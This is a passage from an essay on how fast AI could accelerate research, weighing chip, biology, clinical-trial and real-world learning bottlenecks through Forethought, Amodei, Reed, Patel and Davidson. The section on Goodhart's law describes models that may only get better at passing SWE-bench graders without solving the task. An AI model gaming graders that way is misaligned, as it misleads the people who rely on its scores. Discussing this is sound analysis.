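The ceiling on research in Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how fast AI would have to take over people's work. At an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the share of work left to people quadruples that ceiling, assuming AI does its own tasks with unlimited speed. With a β of 1, software also quadruples in the long run. If the human share halves every nine months, software doubles every four and a half months, which is about today's pace. If it halves every month, software doubles every two weeks, nine times as fast. After a year of monthly halvings, people would be doing about one four-thousandth of their original share. For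 growth to keep accelerating, the halvings would have to come ever faster.

Rapid automation helps when people are the bottleneck, but it is less clear that it helps when the bottleneck is the time a fab takes to process a wafer. An AI system can replace the engineer who monitors the wafer, but processing the wafer will still take as long as before.

### What happens when new chips take time

The six-year simulation has a singularity, meaning that capability reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord proved that this can't happen if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, so the simulation has no fixed delay for fabrication or construction in every round. Research improves the technology continuously, and each improvement immediately helps the next.

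Suppose, for example, that AI does all software research, with a β of 1, and software becomes twice as good every four months on today's chips. Each doubling lets the chips do twice as much research, but it also makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. These effects cancel out, so software keeps doubling every four months until better chips arrive. Chips that are twice as fast would cut the doubling time to two months.

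| Year | Software doublings with no new chips | With chips twice as fast every three years | With chips twice as fast every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

With new chips every year, the fourth year brings as much software progress as eight years at the original pace. With new chips every three years, progress doesn't reach that speed until the tenth year. Neither case has a singularity, but in both, years' worth of progress eventually happens in months, and the delay between chips mainly determines when.

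Yearly doublings are optimistic. The example assumes that a company replaces all its chips at once, but OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in the first year. HotHardware says the next version is reportedly due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. Jalapeño is also an inference chip, so it could run more AI researchers, but OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for chips to train new models.

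Forethought gives two reasons why a loop can move faster than its slowest part. The first is that the slow parts may contribute little to progress. A new Nvidia design can often go into production without delay, while a better chipmaking machine from the Dutch company ASML has to be built and installed first, and research on basic materials can take even longer. Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress than materials research does. The second reason is that AI may shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build chip factories.

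No one knows how far the delays could shrink. Forethought points out that a population of fruit flies, each with a brain, can double in days, which shows that computing machinery can grow quickly in nature. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a general-purpose chip may take longer to make.

Two of Forethought's scenarios depend on this question. In one, software progress is so large that it sharply reduces the delays in making chips and factories, and hardware starts to improve rapidly before software slows down. In the other, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops take over gradually. In the first scenario, engineers with good ideas for a faster manufacturing process still have to test it on real wafers, which go through the fab at the old speed until the new process works.

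## Biology and medicine, which wait for cells, animals and patients

Engineers can redesign a chip factory to run faster, but biologists have much less control over how quickly a cell divides or a mouse ages. Critics of the intelligence explosion therefore often take their examples from medicine. But some of the delay in developing a drug comes from decisions, calculations and paperwork rather than biology.

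### One drug from idea to approval

Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly, itchy patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that relays inflammatory signals inside cells. Nimbus Therapeutics began work on it in 2011 with the software company Schrödinger and relied on computer simulation far more than drug companies usually did at the time.

According to one of Nimbus's founders in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), the first computer search for suitable molecules was in late 2011, and Nimbus applied to start human trials in November 2019. After the second stage of trials, the Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for up to $6 billion and ran the last stage. Those trials succeeded, as Sami reported in *Takeda’s zasocitinib meets phase III psoriasis endpoints* (January 2026). The US drug regulator, the FDA,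 has since accepted Takeda's application for review, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Time each patient took the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule and testing it in the laboratory | Late 2011 to November 2019 | 8 years | – |
| First human trials | November 2019 to August 2021 | 21 months | 4 weeks |
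| Phase 2, to choose a dose | August 2021 to November 2022 | 15 months | 12 weeks |
| Phase 3, to confirm that it works | November 2022 to January 2026 | 38 months | 16 weeks for the main result, up to 60 weeks in all |
| Application and review | January 2026 to March 2027 (expected) | 14 months | – |

The whole process will have taken 184 months, or just over 15 years. The pandemic delayed the first human trials, so another drug might have taken a little less time.

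Patients were taking the drug for only a small part of that time. According to *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*, the Phase 2 trial enrolled 259 people and assessed their skin after 12 weeks, but lasted 15 months. Most of the remaining year was presumably spent finding patients, who join a few at a time, and processing the results. The two main Phase 3 trials had 1,801 patients in 21 countries and, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), lasted 52 and 60 weeks.

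Computers did speed up the early work. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article from Schrödinger, reports that the team assessed more than 13,000 molecules in software, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory. No laboratory would have made all 13,000, so the time saved is hard to know. But the team spent several years targeting a part of TYK2 that is nearly identical in three related proteins, and a drug that also blocks those can have side effects. Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could work by attaching to a different part. Nimbus switched to that part and had the cores of very tightly binding molecules in about three months. A cleverer team might have switched sooner, but someone still had to do the experiment that showed the other site would work.

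### If all the thinking took no time

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up for zasocitinib if we know how much of the 184 months was spent thinking, which the dates alone don't show. One simple guess is that the eight years before human trials were all thinking and everything afterwards was waiting. Eliminating the thinking time would then cut the total to 88 months, making development 2.1 times faster. This guess overestimates the thinking time in the early years, when chemists also had to make and test molecules, and underestimates it in the later years, when people spent time planning trials and writing up results.

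| Time that remains | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the first eight years, and everything after | 136 | 1.4 |
| Everything after the first eight years | 88 | 2.1 |
| Three-quarters of everything after the first eight years | 66 | 2.8 |
| Only the time patients took the drug | 17 | 10.5 |
| Only the time they took it before each trial's main result | 7 | 25 |

Instant thinking would therefore make this drug arrive perhaps two or three times sooner. The last two rows assume much more than instant thinking, including that all patients enrol on the first day and that the regulator decides immediately. They also leave out safety tests on animals.

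The table shows how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If one in ten succeeded today and better choices about which drugs to test raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. AI could also develop hundreds of drugs in parallel if there were enough laboratories and patients.

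### Four reasons for waiting

Biologists wait for living things to grow, for effects to appear, for their turn, and for permission. Money, robots and better choices reduce some of these waits much more than others.

| Delay | Example | Money | Robots | Better choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological growth | Breeding mice with the right genes | More trials at once, but no faster | Save only handling time | Use a faster-growing organism |
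| Follow-up that is itself the measurement | Seeing whether a drug slows ageing | Little help | Little help | Find a reliable early sign |
| Queues and supplies | Waiting for chemicals, machines or volunteers | Helps a lot | Help a lot, except with volunteers | Run fewer wasted trials |
| Approvals | Ethics committees and drug regulators | Some help | No help | Produce clearer evidence |

Waiting for cells to grow slows even simple troubleshooting. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Stephen Malina, who runs machine learning engineering at the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, compares a programmer whose code fails with a biologist whose cells won't grow. The programmer can check a possible cause within minutes, while each round of the biologist's tests takes days. The biologist may suspect the growth medium, an ingredient added at the wrong moment or a warm corner of the incubator.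 A well-funded laboratory could test all the possible causes at once in separate dishes, but it would still wait days for the results.

The time an experiment takes depends heavily on the organism. Adding a gene to the bacterium *E. coli* takes a few days. With mice, Malina thinks it is nearly impossible to finish a full cycle in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Some mouse experiments take far longer because the disease being studied appears only in old animals.

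Follow-up is the hardest delay to avoid because researchers need to see what happens over time. Transformer suggests that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A blood test or other reliable early measure of ageing could reduce that to months. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that such a measure may be what research on ageing needs most. But it has to stay accurate when people try to improve it. Dyeing grey hair, for example, removes a sign of age without slowing ageing. Researchers would also have to show that a drug which improves the blood test lengthens lives, most directly by waiting to see how long the people who take it live.

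Queues are the easiest delay to shorten, and companies have already shortened some of them. Plasmidsaurus sequences a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, overnight for $15. Adaptyv Bio guarantees results within three weeks on whether a designed protein attaches to its target. Malina complains that many other laboratory services still take days just to quote a price. Recruiting patients also involves a queue, but robots can't increase the number of people with a rare disease.

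Biomedical researchers also have to wait for institutions to fund and approve their work. The biologist Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive after the application, and that most proposals need years of revision first. Getting permission to work with patients, animals, dangerous microbes or private genetic data can take many more months. AI might write the applications in minutes, but researchers would still have to wait for committees to meet.

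### Fast searches and a fast laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that shows how uneven AI's help can be. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that many important tools in biology began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. For example, biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial system, as a repeating pattern in DNA and later adapted it for editing genes.

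Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In about 21 hours, they found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, chose 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20. An agent spotted a repeating pattern similar to CRISPR's next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic estimated that this kind of analysis takes an experienced scientist weeks to months.

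People then did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the repeats are copied into a set of short RNA molecules, but weeks after the announcement nobody knew what the system does, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a report by CNN. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that unpublished work he had shared with Claude contained essentially the same finding, though he did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic told The Irish Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, according to the newspaper's *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

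Suppose the search would have taken a person two months, and working out what the enzyme does takes a year. In that case, the agents made the search about 70 times faster but shortened the project only from 14 months to just over 12. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, similarly told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

OpenAI's protein experiments got as far as laboratory tests. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI describes asking GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets, some of them involved in cancer or immune disease. The model wrote code that generated the shapes. Specialized biology models then proposed the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco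 objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs and 35 of them, about 11%, attached to their target. Eighteen of those 35 attached to the same target, and another target had only one success.

At a success rate of 11%, a batch of 20 designs has a 90% chance of containing at least one that works. At a rate of 1%, the laboratory would need about 230 designs for the same chance. Better design therefore reduces the number of trials and may save whole rounds of them, but it doesn't shorten the test in each remaining round.

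General-purpose models are not yet the best tool for designing proteins. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized protein model, reported higher success rates, but adds that these rates depend on how strictly researchers select designs before testing. Some scientists also suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences, differing in 44 places, for the same new shape, and both showed signs of attaching.

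Anthropic's models have done similar work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a protein from scratch to attach to a target used to take months per target, while Claude worked in a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of chip time. But a protein that attaches to its target still needs much more work to become a medicine. Nimbus, for example, had molecules that blocked TYK2 years before it had one worth testing in people.

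Laboratory work can also get faster. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Malina gives two to four weeks for mouse experiments on a small budget, so a one-day cycle is 14 to 28 times shorter, although the two may not involve the same tests. A team that waited for each result before designing the next drug could run seven rounds a week instead of one or two a month. Capable's throughput would also depend on how many drugs it can test in each round, which Blekhman does not report.

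AI, which designs the drugs, is only one of the six parts of Capable's system. The company built its own animal facility, got its experiments approved in advance and kept vets on standby. It is now hiring engineers to connect robots that handle liquids. Nearly all of this reduces the time spent waiting in queues and for approvals. It doesn't speed up the biology of the mice, so a one-day test could measure how much of a drug reaches the blood, but not whether a tumour returns three months later.

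### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei has made the best-known optimistic forecast about AI in biology. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicts that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This could include preventing or curing most cancers, nearly all infectious diseases and Alzheimer's, and doubling the human lifespan.

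His argument rests on a small number of discoveries. Amodei, who used to work in biology himself, estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not just a long search.
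- Many could have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
- Many came from small projects that few people thought promising.

CRISPR is a good example of a delay caused by a lack of ideas, but it is weaker evidence about the average discovery, because people remember the cases that look obvious in hindsight. Scientists who make one famous discovery also get more money and better students, which could help explain why they make another.

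Amodei lists several limits on research speed that would remain: cells and animals run at a fixed speed, some experiments must follow others, data may be missing or poor, living things are too complicated to predict, and laws and institutions restrict researchers. He therefore expects a roughly tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would average at least 100 years of progress per year.

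The two positions are consistent if the main limit is how many experiments can be run one after another. If each experiment takes six months, ten years allows 20 in a row, but one year allows only two. Human biologists could run 200 in a row over a century, so his forecast requires AI to make the same discoveries with a tenth as many successive steps. He thinks this is plausible because many discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them in parallel.

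Clinical trials are the most obvious difficulty. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. The statistics support him. If 11% of patients recover without a drug and 71% recover with it, a trial needs about 12 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises recovery only from 30% to 35%, the trial needs about 1,800 in each group. Amodei points out that regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. He thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast, with a few tries and many drugs in parallel.

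The figures of 71% and 11% come from one of zasocitinib's Phase 3 trials, and zasocitinib is an awkward case for this argument. The drug works very well and the FDA has given it a priority review, but it will still have taken more than seven years to get from the application to start human trials to the expected decision. Part of the reason may be that a large benefit doesn't make side effects easier to find. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

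A year would also be tight for this drug. Its three trials required a combined 32 weeks of treatment before their main results, which would leave under five months for everything else. If regulators insisted on the full 60 weeks of the longest trial, a year would be impossible. The vaccines show that institutions can move much faster in an emergency, but not that they could do so for every promising drug.

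### The sceptics and the engineers

Blekhman thinks AI will eventually transform science but expects little acceleration soon, because it speeds up work that was never the main cause of delay. If reading papers and forming hypotheses takes up 5% of a project's time, then making those tasks 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total, far less than a grant decision within four weeks would save.

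The 5% is an illustration, though, and it assumes that AI only reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Amodei envisions a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs the people or robots who run them, and invents new methods. A company with its own money can also avoid some of the delays Blekhman describes. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first discovery that September, in less time than a typical grant takes to arrive.

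There is more serious disagreement about robots. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that a good student does fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks almost by instinct, and that robots are not close to matching this. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* thinks Amodei's essay is too cautious, because human-like robots alone could make real-world experiments at least ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, robots could do this only where human handling takes up at least nine-tenths of an experiment's time. That might be true of some chemistry, but not of an experiment in which cells grow for two weeks.

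Malina agrees that biology is harder than software, but thinks biologists tolerate far more delay than they need to. Joining pieces of DNA took several steps fifteen years ago and now often takes one. In directed evolution, researchers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best versions, and a robotic system called PRANCE does this without a person overseeing each round. Directed evolution works only when researchers can measure the property they want and reach it in small steps. For other problems, Malina wants software that predicts results, such as whether a given cell will make a given protein, which now takes weeks to check in the laboratory.

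Faster tests can also be worse. Blekhman discusses Robin, an AI system that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. A commenter noticed that Robin had proposed testing drugs on cells taken directly from the eye, but that the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was quicker and easier to get. If the cell line behaves differently from a real eye, researchers may run many rounds of tests quickly and draw the wrong conclusions.

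### Building superintelligence or using it

AI companies don't need cells, mice or patients to make AI better at AI research. Recently, biology has learned at least as much from AI as AI has from biology. For example, Amodei mentions a mechanism that researchers discovered in AI systems and others later found in mouse brains. Mind uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer, would be an exception because it would require a great deal of slow biology. But Amodei thinks it would probably take more than five to ten years even with powerful AI, and nobody in the main debate relies on it.

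Zasocitinib's 15 years therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI research could accelerate explosively, but they matter a great deal for how soon patients would benefit.

It is harder to say what these delays imply for superintelligence in every field, including medicine. Amodei compares the situation to particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too little data to choose between them. An AI system could likewise be a far better biologist than any person, because it chose better experiments and learned more from each result, and still not know which drugs slow ageing. But human biologists learn to choose and interpret experiments partly by watching their own fail. If AI has to learn the same way, slow trials would delay its progress as a biologist as well as its discovery of cures.

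## Self-driving cars and other skills learned by practice in the world

Driving is the best-documented example of a skill that AI had to learn partly by practising in the physical world. People who doubt that AI could become superintelligent in every field within months often argue that because driving took so long to learn, running a company or negotiating a ceasefire will too.

### Four hours for chess, two decades for driving

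In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned from the result of each game, so it played better games, which taught it more. According to Transformer, it mastered chess in four hours of training. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, but the process took over two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which engineers used to improve the software again.

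Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety. AlphaZero could lose a million games of chess without hurting anyone, so DeepMind could run as many games as its chips allowed. A company can't put a million untested cars on the road, so each round of practice can be only somewhat larger or harder than the one before.

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 miles of test driving and needs a round of 100 million miles to encounter enough rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van at night. Reaching that size takes 17 more rounds if each can be twice as large as the last, but only five if each can be ten times as large. If each round takes a year, the more cautious schedule takes 12 years longer.

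In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless cars, and none of them finished. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road in 2020, but Teslas still needed an attentive driver that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cited Musk's forecast in *AGI Has Been Delayed* and noted that he had been warning for over two years that driverless cars were further off than many people thought.

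By late 2026, driverless cars were common in some American cities. In September, Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides that month, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, takes this figure from state data, which also show 201 collisions from July to September, counting even the slightest contact. That is six per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

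Waymo's cars still need some help from remote staff, who stepped in about four times per 100 rides. The company stopped driving on freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. California approved a much larger service area in August, but Waymo said it would expand gradually.

### Learning to drive and proving it

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If people can learn that quickly, nothing about driving itself requires decades. The AI Futures Project suggests that the real problem is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice, and sees no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people.

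Teenagers learning to drive have an advantage over self-driving cars, because they have spent 16 years moving around and watching things move. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that even if all 16 years count, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The gap depends heavily on how one measures it. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours, and Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts Waymo's total in the millions of hours, which is only tens of times as much.

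In a discussion below its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that earlier experience helps people learn to drive. It expects the same of future AI, which could draw on 999 earlier tasks when learning its thousandth.

Self-driving cars also took so long because companies had to show that they were safe. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test, even though some of them will crash, but it expects much more evidence from a company that wants to run thousands of identical drivers. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars' fatal crash rate was no higher. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026. At that rate, 300 million miles would take 27 months. A fleet ten times larger could finish in under three months, but a regulator might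 want the evidence before allowing such a fleet.

A more efficient learner would need less practice, but it would take just as many miles to show that it rarely kills people. Companies can look at signs that appear sooner, such as minor collisions, but a drop in those doesn't always mean fewer deaths.

Driving is a weaker objection to a rapid intelligence explosion than it first appears. An AI system that drove superbly after a week of practice would already have the skill, even if nobody could prove it for two years. Some of the two decades of work on self-driving cars went into gaining the public's trust, which matters more for using superintelligence than for creating it.

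### Reed's case for waiting

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He doubts that superintelligence in other fields would follow quickly, and his argument has five steps:

1. An AI system, like a person, becomes good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies don't have the data that this practice would require.
3. Better sample efficiency can't solve this, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
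4. Simulations and artificial data can't solve it either.
5. AI will therefore have to learn most skills by doing real work throughout the economy.

He cites the unevenness of AI's abilities as evidence that it needs to practise. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lost at tic-tac-toe. If training gave AI a single general ability, he would expect fewer such gaps. Companies also seem to fill the gaps one at a time. They buy virtual environments in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. One supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single failure.

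Reed argues that the internet's plentiful writing about most jobs is the wrong kind of data for learning to do them. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that predicts the next line is already doing the job, whereas a biography of a president describes the work without recording how to do it. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks that for most tasks, AI companies are where they would be with programming if the internet had never existed.

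If he is right, a more efficient learner would gain little, because it would have no data to learn from. In practice there is usually some data. Firms have emails, recordings and records of past decisions, and a new human negotiator also starts with advice and a few supervised attempts. But AI companies mostly don't have those records, and Reed expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise.

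### Goodhart's law and the market

An AI company could instead have its models practise on invented tasks. Reed's first objection is that, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school judged only by exam results may teach its pupils to pass exams and little else.

Reed's example in AI is SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. He reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a model's solutions and the maintainers would accept half of those, so the real success rate is 20%. After more training, the grader accepts 80%. Researchers who see only the grader's scores can't tell whether the real success rate has doubled to 40%, or is still 20% because the model has only become better at passing the grader.

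Reed calls progress of the second kind a "Goodhart Singularity". For example, AI inside a datacentre would score better and better on tests of running a restaurant, then fail when it opened one. This is a good reason to check AI's performance in the real world, but the check may not have to be large. In the programming example, maintainers could tell 20% from 40% by reviewing 100 randomly chosen solutions. Such a check is much harder when each attempt takes a year and costs as much as a restaurant.

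Reed's other objection, which he describes as more speculative, comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made a similar point earlier. Reed infers that some information doesn't exist until a market creates it. For example, nobody knows how many parents will pay $30 for a new toy. The parents will decide in the shop, after seeing what rival toys cost and what other children have, so no simulator could contain the answer, however intelligent it was.

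Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within about five minutes his plans have little to do with what the other players are doing.

The market argument is convincing about prediction. But AI would only have to do far better than the best people to be superintelligent at selling toys, and they also have to launch a toy to find out whether it sells. The argument doesn't show that AI would learn more slowly than they do once the first sales figures arrived. It also has little bearing on questions that don't depend on what people want, such as whether a new drone can fly in heavy rain.

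Reed considers a version of this reply in which automated researchers might invent a method of continual learning, so that an AI system keeps learning while it works, as people do. Such a system could leave the datacentre knowing little about restaurants and quickly become excellent at running them. He answers that researchers need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method is best. Evolution had such a set when it shaped the human brain, he argues, but researchers can't get one inside a datacentre.

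He allows for two exceptions. AI companies can be their own customers in programming and in some marketing, communications and legal work, so they already get real-world practice in them. They could also build their own factories or firms to create the missing data, but he thinks this would be slow and expensive.

### Patel's gap between people and machines

Patel reaches similar conclusions by comparing how people and AI learn. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The models therefore get roughly 50,000 to a million times as much text.

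Patel rejects the common reply that evolution did most of our learning for us, because the human genome holds only about three gigabytes and what a leading model learns takes up terabytes. Another common reply is that children also learn from sights and sounds, but people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent.

A third reply is that larger models learn more from the same data, so AI might catch up simply by growing. Patel uses a standard formula to argue that it can't. A model's prediction error is approximately:

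error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a company splits its computing power between N and D to minimize error, the term for model size is β/α, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error, so the model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny compared with a gap of at least thousands.

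The calculation applies only to models that learn the way current ones do. It implies that closing the gap will require a new learning method, and Davidson agrees that one might be necessary.

Patel thinks companies can make a lot of money without AI that learns like a human. Training a model on a common office task takes huge amounts of data, but millions of copies can then use the skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that this strategy makes little sense if a human-like learner is close. Companies that expected to have one soon would not need to teach their models separately how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. But a company that expects such a learner soon might still reasonably train models in office skills, since those skills bring in money now.

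Current models can leave written notes for their next session, but Patel doubts that notes are enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a series of beginner saxophonists who each play once and leave notes for the next. No beginner would play well on the first try, however good the notes became.

He is more optimistic than Reed about what happens when AI learns on the job. Many copies could work in different parts of the economy and combine what they learned. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in an earlier post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Companies would also have a strong reason to release their best models quickly. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If Mythos had been capable of continual learning, Anthropic would have missed four months of lessons from customers.

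Even so, Patel expects diminishing returns. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing new.

People at Anthropic have been more confident that continual learning is near. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come.

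### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that today's AI learns inefficiently and that AI companies don't have enough data about most jobs. But he thinks critics imagine the wrong plan. In his reply, which Forethought published in September 2026, he argues that the explosion would begin with AI research, where companies have all the real practice they need. Automated researchers would use that practice to develop a much more efficient way of learning, and AI would learn thousands of other jobs only after that.

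The reply depends on distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network that has learned only chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. The human brain evolved in people who hunted on the savanna, but it can learn string theory. Davidson concludes that a learning method AI develops on digital tasks would probably work on physical ones.

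Davidson also thinks AI companies would have a better chance than evolution, which did not select people for their ability to do string theory. Companies could develop a method on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and then test it on very different tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialised accounting software or navigating government computer systems. Success on all of these and on a few physical tasks would be good evidence that the method worked more widely. He sees several ways to find such a method, including better use of what a model reads while it works, artificial data based on a small number of real examples, and a large search for entirely new approaches.

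An efficient learner would still need some experience of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in an occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI over 300 years of experience. After that, copies of the AI could practise in parallel and share what they learned. If the next advance in a field took 1,000 experiments, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

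| Source of experience | Total experience | Longest unbroken period |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's career | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 people recorded for four months | About 330 years | 4 months |
| 10,000 AI copies working for a year | 10,000 years | 1 year |

The middle column supports Davidson, because in a year AI could collect far more experience than any expert has in a lifetime. His reply is weaker in the last column, because none of the recordings would show what happened five years after a decision. AI would therefore learn more from them about treating a broken arm than about leading a company through a recession. Old records could fill part of this gap.

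Reed told Transformer that collecting data would be much slower than this. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks such delays would add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI companies, said that a shortage of human experts limits this work and that rushing it produces "slop". According to the article, recordings of experts at work are also probably too unstructured for present methods. Davidson could reply that a better learning method would make sense of messy recordings, since human apprentices manage it.

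Davidson worries more that firms would refuse to share their data because doing so might help their competitors. An AI company could offer them equity in return, or train a model that only they could use. He expects some firms to refuse, but thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted AI, its rivals could not refuse for long. He guesses that AI would learn most of the work in such industries within a year of the software explosion. He would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion itself take more than twice as long.

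### The premise they dispute

Reed and Davidson agree that AI needs practice in the world and that a model trained on one skill is often bad at others. They disagree about whether researchers can find a learning method that works in nearly every field by testing it mainly on digital tasks.

If researchers can improve the learning method without slow practice in many fields, AI needs real data mainly to check the method and then to learn each job. Both could happen within months for jobs with quick results. If researchers do need that slow practice, each improvement to the method has to wait for its results.

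Davidson's examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer between fields, though people remember methods that transferred, such as the transformer, and forget those that worked in only one field. The examples are weaker evidence that a method stays efficient when it transfers. Neural networks work for driving as well as for image recognition and chess, but self-driving cars still needed enormous amounts of data. AlphaZero also needed a great many games of Go, and could play that many only because each game takes so little time and computation.

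Waymo's growth shows a more modest kind of transfer. It opened in three more cities in September, which it could not have done if its cars had to learn to drive from scratch in each one. But a new city resembles the cities where Waymo already operates much more than a restaurant resembles a computer program.

### Freelance work and robots

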